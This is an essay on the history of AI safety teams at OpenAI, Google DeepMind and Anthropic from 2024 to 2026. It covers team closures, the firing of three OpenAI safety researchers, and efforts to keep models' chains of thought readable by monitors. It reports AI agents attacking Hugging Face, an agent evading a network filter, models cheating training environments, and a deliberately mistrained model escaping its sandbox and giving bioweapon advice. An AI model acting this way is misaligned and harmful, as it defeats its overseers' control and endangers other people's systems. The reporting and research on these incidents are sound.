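Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within days of each other in mid-May 2024, but explained them very differently. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted Sutskever as confident that OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

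Sutskever's friendly words are weak evidence that he was content. According to Kahn, OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing staff to criticise the company and allowed it to take back their vested shares if they did, and anyone who refused to sign would lose the shares too. After the news site Vox revealed these terms, Altman said that he had been unaware of them, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that it would change the paperwork. The terms also help explain why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous, since some said they feared losing their shares.

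OpenAI did not dispute that the team no longer existed as a separate group. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), the company told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. The order of events is uncertain. Kahn reported that after Leike resigned, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. But in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said the change began "weeks ago". If that is right, the reorganisation began before the team's leaders left, so their departures did not cause it, and it may have been one of their reasons for leaving.

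Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, later gave a different date. According to the Mendocino Voice, she testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that her team would close and that the Superalignment team would also disband. The reports from May 2024 are better evidence because journalists wrote them at the time and OpenAI confirmed the change.

There is a reasonable case for what OpenAI did, because researchers who work alongside the people training the next model may be able to change how they train it, while a separate team can write papers that nobody in the company uses. Holmes took that possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. But scattered researchers have no budget or leader of their own, and it is harder for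 outsiders to tell how much of the 20 per cent they are getting.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of the models OpenAI was developing and less theoretical work on making future ones safe. The team's best-known research was already experimental, however, so the change was in the purpose of the safety research. OpenAI had said it created the team to find methods that would still work on systems nobody could supervise, but the purpose was now to check the next product.

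Salib, a law professor, argued that the resignations were evidence that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He reasoned that OpenAI had the best models to study, excellent colleagues and immense resources, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company no longer supported the work. He rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike could then have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. His argument depends on OpenAI having been the best place for safety research. Leike went to Anthropic, another frontier company, within two weeks, so he gave up less than Salib supposed. Even so, Leike knew OpenAI well and had concluded that he could do the work better elsewhere.

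### Where the people and research went

Leike took up the same subject at Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe superhuman system as its first and only product. OpenAI put John Schulman, another of its co-founders, in charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic that August. The team's work had lost three leaders in nine months, counting from Sutskever's withdrawal.

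Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among those who had also left by late August. Including Sutskever and Leike, at least five of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had gone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future general AI. His estimate covered a wider group than the Superalignment team. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people individually giving up.

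Some of the research continued inside the company. Kokotajlo said that several former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But he also said that researchers who tried to publish on the risks of general AI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what they could publish. OpenAI's spokesperson defended its safety record and its scientific approach to risk in general terms. If Kokotajlo was right, OpenAI may have continued some safety research that never reached the rest of the field.

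Papers from the team's lines of work still appeared after it closed. In June 2024 OpenAI released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which presented a way to break GPT-4's internal activity into millions of separate patterns, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which a model trained to criticise computer code helped people find mistakes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* followed in July and described how to train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one could check. Leike was an author of all three, although he had already left. The peer-reviewed version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also came out that summer, in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference. Research published so soon after a team closes was mostly done before the closure, so these papers show that OpenAI released the team's finished work but give little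 evidence of how much new work it was starting.

OpenAI lost people, including the two it had chosen to lead the project. The field lost less, because the team's methods were public and several of its researchers could carry on elsewhere. It did lose the experiments the team could not get compute for, and nobody can say what they would have found. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The field also lost a group of about 25 people working towards one goal with a deadline, inside the company whose models they most needed to study.

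Some people would not count this as a loss. Goldman noted that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the safety community exaggerated the threat from future systems, and that such critics wanted more attention to how people use AI. But work on controlling future systems had already helped companies control existing ones, so even these critics could hardly object to all of the team's methods.

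The Superalignment researchers could stay in their field more easily than von Foerster's students, who had few jobs in cybernetics to go to. More than one company was building frontier models and wanted people who knew how to align them. But Leike could keep working on alignment with access to frontier models only by joining another company that sold them.

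## OpenAI's later safety teams and the dismissals of October 2026

In October 2024, five months after dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI closed another safety team, AGI Readiness. The team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned that month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). In his farewell essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and fewer constraints on what he could publish. OpenAI did not appoint a successor. The economic researchers moved to the company's chief economist, the other members joined various teams, and Brundage handed some projects to a new group called Mission Alignment.

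OpenAI set up Mission Alignment in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to help staff and the public understand the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Despite its name, the team did not do technical alignment research. It lasted about 16 months. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the group of six or seven people and moved them to other teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made Achiam its "chief futurist". By then, tracing a project from AGI Readiness meant following it through two reorganisations.

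These two closures are weaker evidence of a retreat from safety research than the end of Superalignment was. Neither group trained or tested models, so OpenAI lost their advice but no experiments. That advice could still be unwelcome. When Brundage left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and afterward no team was responsible for telling management this.

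### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team was closer to the products. It estimated how much a model could help someone cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI established the team in December 2023 along with a Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would track such risks. The framework covered hacking, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

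The team soon lost two leaders. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became, as he put it, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change at the time. When Obsolete asked about Candela, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose chair would serve for one year, had taken over all safety governance.

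The work was therefore already spread across teams more than a year before the Financial Times reported, in August 2026, that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of that report for The Next Web, senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

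OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The publication conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and Constantin pointed out that nobody disputed the arrangement itself.

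In both accounts, specialists handle each danger separately under one executive, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement does not settle this, because it names no head of Preparedness below Jain and does not say how many staff there are. OpenAI seems to have kept the people and most of the original questions. The statement does not mention persuasion, but it was a short reply to a reporter and may not be a full list.

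If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI lost a group that considered all of a model's dangers together. An agent that breaks into another company's servers needs skill at hacking, a tendency to exceed its instructions, and the ability to avoid notice. A specialist in any one of these could miss the combination. Jain could look for it herself, but she also had to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

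### The merger of safety and research

Jain got her position through a larger reorganisation. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, adds that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Jain would replace him temporarily. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

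The memo came before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, so the merger was not a response to it. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The memo came too late to have had much influence on the models involved, so the attack is weak evidence about whether the merger was a good idea.

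People who prefer separate safety teams argue that somebody has to be able to refuse. A head of safety who reports to a research leader must persuade the executive whose model she wants to delay, and the chief executive may never hear about their disagreement. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from 2024, describes how such teams tend to end. Executives lose interest and gradually cut funding, and some of the staff speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and declares its work to be everyone's responsibility, so nobody in particular is accountable if the work isn't done.

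As with Superalignment, the argument for merging is that safety researchers can achieve more inside model development. Heidecke's group, for example, worked on rule-based rewards, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers against written rules during training. Researchers outside the training process could not use this method. A separate team may also discover a danger only after the company has spent its money and planned a launch.

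These arguments are about different jobs. Researchers who change how a model learns need to work with the people training it, while whoever approves a release needs some distance from those people. A company could merge safety research with model training and keep release decisions separate. OpenAI seems to have done this in part, since the Safety Advisory Group still existed in October 2026. Being separate had not given Superalignment much influence, however, since managers still turned down its requests for computing power.

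### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI stopped work on its own models several times in the three months after the merger. On 18 August it said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

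The September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The pause was apparently still in force at the end of October, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to keep it until independent oversight existed.

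OpenAI also dropped its plan for an October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions show that a company with a merged safety organisation can stop, but it is harder to tell how much the safety staff contributed to them. By the time OpenAI announced the August pause, its agents had broken into another company, and Hugging Face had made the attack public. Even a company with no safety researchers might have paused at that point.

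GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety work had influence, because OpenAI's own tests found the fault and the company withheld the model from customers. Supporters of merging expect safety work to operate this way. But the reports do not identify who made the decision or whether anyone in safety had to overcome opposition to it. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny that month, and another malfunctioning agent would have been bad for business as well as dangerous.

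The release of GPT-6 Astra in early September suggests the opposite. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak was among the louder voices inside OpenAI warning about the model's alignment and how hard it was to monitor. OpenAI released it anyway, at first to a limited set of organisations and with restrictions on its hacking abilities, which safety staff may have helped to win. OpenAI dismissed Korbak within a month of the release.

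### Three researchers and the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety and alignment. The Indian Express (2026) reports that all three played a central part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, while KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, says only two of them worked on it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators, and Balesni has said he was involved too.

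Wang was better known for campaigning for "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up. She coined the word, according to the letter that the three later published. In July, over a thousand staff at the leading companies signed an open letter calling for pacing. Altman endorsed the idea in September, about three weeks before OpenAI dismissed her.

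Korbak and Balesni specialised in reading the chain of thought, the written steps a reasoning model works through before it answers. OpenAI has sold such models since late 2024. Someone checking a model can read the steps and may find a plan to cheat. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve this view into their systems. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The view could be lost if a company finds a design that performs better by doing more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

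OpenAI's staff used the chains of thought to work out what their agents had done to Hugging Face. The company also brought in METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in Hindustan Times, describes friction over how much METR could see. Glaese wanted to prevent outsiders from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property, and Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to it. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs.

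Glaese was now responsible both for the research whose secrets OpenAI wanted to protect and for the safety work that needed outside scrutiny. A separate head of safety might have argued harder for access but would still have had to accept the company's limits. The inquiry under Glaese did produce a damaging report. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to the Hindustan Times article, the report prompted the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to resign and publicly warn of human extinction.

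### The leak inquiry

During the METR inquiry, Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for such an agreement, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

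On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that a new technique made GPT-6 Astra more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Security officers called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of the researchers had set those messages to delete themselves.

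About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside OpenAI. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

The three give different accounts of what OpenAI told them, and the company has answered only parts of each:

| Researcher | Safety work | Reason given, by the researcher's account | OpenAI's public answer |
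|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he used disappearing messages | Signal was not an approved channel, but it was not the sole reason |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | He communicated with METR in the wrong way through unsanctioned channels, and he used disappearing messages | The same |
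| Wang | Campaign to slow AI development | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang's account is the most detailed. Financial Express reports that OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, that nobody did, and that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, she says, told the executive immediately.

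### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety and mission committees on 8 October. They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had acted within OpenAI's working norms at the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field, and set clear rules on working with outside safety organisations.

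The day before, OpenAI had told staff in a memo that it strongly agreed with these recommendations. In its public statement of 9 October, it said that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. OpenAI said that the decision was not about raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It said that it was "deeply sad" and that it had supported the researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator.

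The researchers thought the official reason was a pretext. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni said publicly that the company had punished them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He invited OpenAI to send them any specific concerns in writing.

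OpenAI has added little since. It referred to a "pattern of misconduct" in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, which followed the Journal's investigation, but gave no details. Wiblin observed in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that OpenAI still would not say exactly what the larger breach was. The public evidence up to December 2026 therefore consists mostly of the researchers' accounts, which OpenAI has neither confirmed nor contradicted in detail.

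### How well each account fits the evidence

OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that staff had long complained about lax controls. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The case came to light after the dismissals and has no known connection with the three researchers, but it suggests that the danger was real. Anthropic also guarded its designs. It gave METR much wider access that October, but told its staff not to share model architectures because the risk of a leak was too high.

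The researchers' earlier public statements also support OpenAI's case. Balesni had written publicly, while an employee, that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. If the company had wanted to punish criticism, it could have done so before the leak. A critic of OpenAI could reply that the summer's incidents had made the same opinions much more damaging.

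Deleting the messages hurt both sides, because they could have proved whether a researcher passed on a secret. OpenAI could reasonably distrust employees whose conversations with a suspected leaker it could no longer check. Korbak answers that people across Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic good security. He had also communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal system, so some of their exchanges should have remained available.

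Wiblin thinks the official reasons look like pretexts, because OpenAI dismissed three people at the same hour for three different and rather weak reasons. This is suggestive, but a single leak inquiry could also find different breaches by different people, and a company might then act on them all at once. Wang's case is harder to explain, because OpenAI's statement promised to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and the company says it had no problem with her access to the inbox. Either her account is complete and OpenAI dismissed her for a mistake she had reported herself, or OpenAI knows something it has not made public.

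An earlier dismissal affects how much people trust the company. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked there before moving to reasoning research. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may explain OpenAI's reticence in 2026, because the company had named the offending act and looked worse as a result. thezvi also grants that an employer may have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish what it knows.

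Balesni wrote on X that part of him wished the dismissals had resulted from a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a chaotic summer. That explanation fits the public facts at least as well as deliberate retaliation does. It would account for the inconsistent reasons and the lack of anything in writing without requiring OpenAI's leaders to have lied about their motives. It would also mean that the company dismissed three of its safety researchers without good cause. Only the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, which the company holds, could show which explanation is right.

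### The host's control over contact with outsiders

OpenAI chose to admit METR, decided what METR could see and made Korbak the contact. It also wrote the rules on confidential information, investigated the suspected breach and judged the result. No outside body had to agree to the dismissals. OpenAI would have had these powers whether the three researchers had leaked secrets or had done exactly what their managers asked.

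The boundary was also hard to see. The researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI was developing its procedures as it went, because nobody had run such an investigation before. If OpenAI is right, three people who did this sort of work for a living misjudged or ignored the limits, whereas the researchers' account is that they stayed within them and were dismissed anyway. In either case, a colleague questioned by an outside assessor would be wise to say less.

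Clearer rules would help with ordinary questions, but they would not remove a conflict over the design of the models. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on its architecture, which is among the secrets a company most wants to keep from its rivals. An employee who thinks a new design is dangerous can hardly tell an outsider why without coming close to describing the design. Balesni tried to solve this by removing the secrets from his proposal, but the company still decides whether he removed enough.

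It is uncertain how far the dismissals have silenced others. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. People who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm this publicly, and thezvi noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

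The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Under the terms, OpenAI still controls what its staff can tell the public through the assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four, cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest. All three dismissed researchers objected that the new arrangements made it easy for the company to hide things.

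Von Foerster had tenure to protect him when he fell out with his university, but Korbak had no such protection. Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and that nobody gave him a reason in writing.

Researchers elsewhere can continue to argue for keeping models' reasoning readable, because the proposal did not depend on OpenAI employing its supporters. Greenblatt had drafted his version at Redwood Research, and the 2025 paper had authors at several companies. But to check whether OpenAI's next model meets the standard, these researchers will need OpenAI's permission and probably help from an employee.

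## Safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the dangers or effects of future AI. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has had a safety team since 2016, according to its recruitment post from early 2025. The team was hiring again in July 2026.

### Ten years at Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), so the safety team has worked under an outside owner from the start. The present team, AGI Safety and Alignment, grew out of two earlier ones. It looks for technical ways to prevent the most severe harms from future systems, while other staff train the current Gemini models to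 behave safely.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reports that the team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. It had nearly doubled, to between 30 and 50 people depending on who was counted, which made it somewhat larger than OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The team had four leaders at the time: Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Legg was its "executive sponsor", the senior manager who backs the group inside the company. By July 2026 Shah led it alone, according to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026). Observer credits Legg with leading the technical AGI safety teams, which probably refers to his role as sponsor.

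OpenAI's Superalignment researchers had complained of too little computing power, but Shah wrote in the 2025 recruitment post that none of his team's projects were short of it. He guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same increase in computing power. He was recruiting, so he had a reason to describe the team's position favourably. The teams' plans also differed, since Superalignment's strategy required a vast amount of computing power, while Shah preferred "roofshots", his term for fairly obvious work that mainly needs doing well.

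The team also trains outside researchers. In the year before the 2025 post, about ten of its members supervised some 50 of them, who produced about 25 papers. Farquhar and Shah describe this as an investment in the field, and report that many of the team's alumni work full-time on safety at DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

### What the team published

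Much of the team's recent research concerns the chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's Balesni and Korbak also wanted to keep readable. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue that a model has to reason in writing on a hard task, so a plan that takes real thought should leave traces that a monitor can find. Many researchers had dismissed the chain of thought as a safety tool because models often reach an answer in one way and write down another. Shah and Farquhar reply that this mostly happens on easy tasks, where a model does not need to write anything to get the answer. The team tested this argument in experiments and devised a measure of how much consecutive reasoning a model's design allows it to do without writing it down. Companies could use the measure to compare new designs before adopting them.

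Another paper described MONA, a method meant to stop systems from learning cheats that take several steps. A system trained on final results may learn to set up a cheat early and collect the reward later. MONA instead rewards each step according to how promising an overseer thinks it is, so the system gains nothing from preparing a cheat that the overseer does not understand. It can still learn long plans, but only those whose value the overseer can recognise.

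The team published plans as well as results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* came out in 2025, and a roadmap for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned followed. These documents show outsiders which problems the team considers unsolved, and would help someone else continue the work if Google closed the team. But Shah and Farquhar write that most of the work on safeguards for Google's models remains unpublished, as do the team's recent experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth.

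### Safety work across Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Much of its safety work is spread across the company, which makes it harder to follow as the history of one team. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says that security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy need rapid improvement, and that it expects many of its goals to need people from many departments. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, co-leads its Alignment Science team.

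Shah guessed in early 2025 that Anthropic's safety staff was substantially larger than DeepMind's. By his rough count, the two companies had published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had published fewer. The comparison needs some caution because Shah was arguing that his own team at DeepMind got more done per person, and a large estimate of Anthropic's staff helped that argument.

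Anthropic's researchers have kept publishing. One March 2026 entry on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method for finding the kinds of question that reliably make a model behave out of character. Another measures how easily one can tell a safety test from ordinary use, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A third describes an automated agent that helps with safety training.

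In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model Claude devised ways to correct alignment failures in models. The results were encouraging, but the failures were narrower than those in real products, and the researchers did not check whether the corrections would survive prolonged further training. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI had dissolved two years earlier, had planned to hand most alignment research over to AI systems, and Anthropic's experiment tested a small version of that plan.

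### When safety faults are product faults

Anthropic uses its safety methods when it trains the models it sells, whereas the Air Force never used what the BCL supplied. Much of the training consists of tasks that a computer scores, known as environments. A model that learns to cheat the scoring is a worse product and is also more dangerous.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several problems the company found in its training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to a reviewer on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. By the spring Anthropic was creating environments faster than its monitors could check them. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own chains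 of thought, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. It found problems in more than a tenth of the environments and fixed them before using those environments again.

To see what would have happened without such checks, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computers and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved much better, as did several models that Anthropic sells. Anthropic ran the test itself, and no company would deliberately train a product on so many faulty environments, but the result supports the claim that a company that neglected this kind of safety work would soon have trouble with its products.

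Interpretability researchers at DeepMind helped build probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Google uses these probes to catch misuse of Gemini. Even an executive who didn't believe in catastrophic risk would have a reason to keep the people who maintain such tools.

But that reason applies only to the research that products need. Shah and Farquhar write that the DeepMind team used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future dangers. The team has since changed its mind and set up an area called Deep Alignment, which works closely with the Gemini teams. Shah and Farquhar describe the overall change as a greater focus on "landing things in production", and they expect a growing share of the team's effort to go towards this.

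The team has reasons for this that do not depend on Google's sales. It now thinks current models may resemble the first systems to speed up AI research, so methods that work on Gemini could carry over. If such systems arrive soon, they may be versions of Gemini. But in the recruitment post from the same month, Farquhar and Shah wrote that the team is interested in far more capable systems because much work on current ones probably won't carry over to those that pose significant risks.

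Both can be true, since systems that speed up research will come before systems that people cannot understand at all. Shah first worried about the later systems. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that success in aligning current models was little evidence about the problems that arise when people can no longer follow a model's arguments. A team could therefore do excellent work on Gemini without making progress on those problems.

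The DeepMind team is still working on them, mainly through debate, and its leaders write that they do not want to lose sight of the goal. Warren McCulloch's section at MIT shows the risk, because its general theory faded while the section stayed the same size, so its headcount would not have revealed the problem.

Sometimes a team changes subject for a good reason, such as disappointing results from a method. In 2024 the DeepMind team relied heavily on sparse autoencoders, the technique OpenAI also used to break a model's internal activity into separate patterns. The team then tried them on practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Outsiders can find it difficult to tell whether researchers dropped a question because it was unproductive or because nobody in the company needed the answer.

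### Founders who share the concern

Critics of AI companies sometimes suspect that safety teams exist to discourage regulation or attract idealistic recruits. Shah answered in the 2025 post that DeepMind's founders already cared about AGI safety in 2010, when showing interest in it could only hurt a young company's prospects. The BCL had no such supporters at the top of the Air Force. Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson understood its work, but they were middle-ranking officials whom the Air Force could remove.

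DeepMind's history suggests that founders can protect a safety team without owning the company, since Google had owned DeepMind for two years when the team began and for about nine when it nearly doubled. But the founders need influence over the owner, which they can lose. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as part of a major restructuring after delayed models and a string of departures. Google abolished the separate post of chief executive at DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet. Suleyman had left Google in 2022, but Legg, the founder closest to the safety team, remains.

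A few weeks later Google announced a change to another DeepMind group. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would move in early September to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the team would lose its independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access. The phrase "AI safety team" in DIGITIMES's headline is misleading, because this was not the AGI Safety and Alignment team. A founder in daily charge might have resisted the move, but it is too early to blame Hassabis's changed role.

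Anthropic's founders still run the company, and a trust can elect directors to its board. The trust is meant to stop investors' interests from overriding the company's mission, but nobody will know how strong that protection is until investors want something the trust opposes. OpenAI's non-profit board also had formal control, but when it removed Sam Altman, he returned within a week. A founder's concern about safety does not guarantee what a company will do either. Anthropic weakened its own safety policy in 2026 while its founders were in charge.

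Sympathetic leaders may not be enough to keep safety researchers either. In September 2026 two members of DeepMind's AGI safety staff announced their resignations. According to Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Bilal Chughtai thought that models were becoming more capable faster than anyone was learning to align them, and called on companies to slow down. Josh Engels had enjoyed his job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He went to METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, to study how misalignment arises in training and whether companies' safeguards are good enough. He could leave DeepMind and still work on safety because the field now has employers that do not build frontier models.

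### Demands from outside

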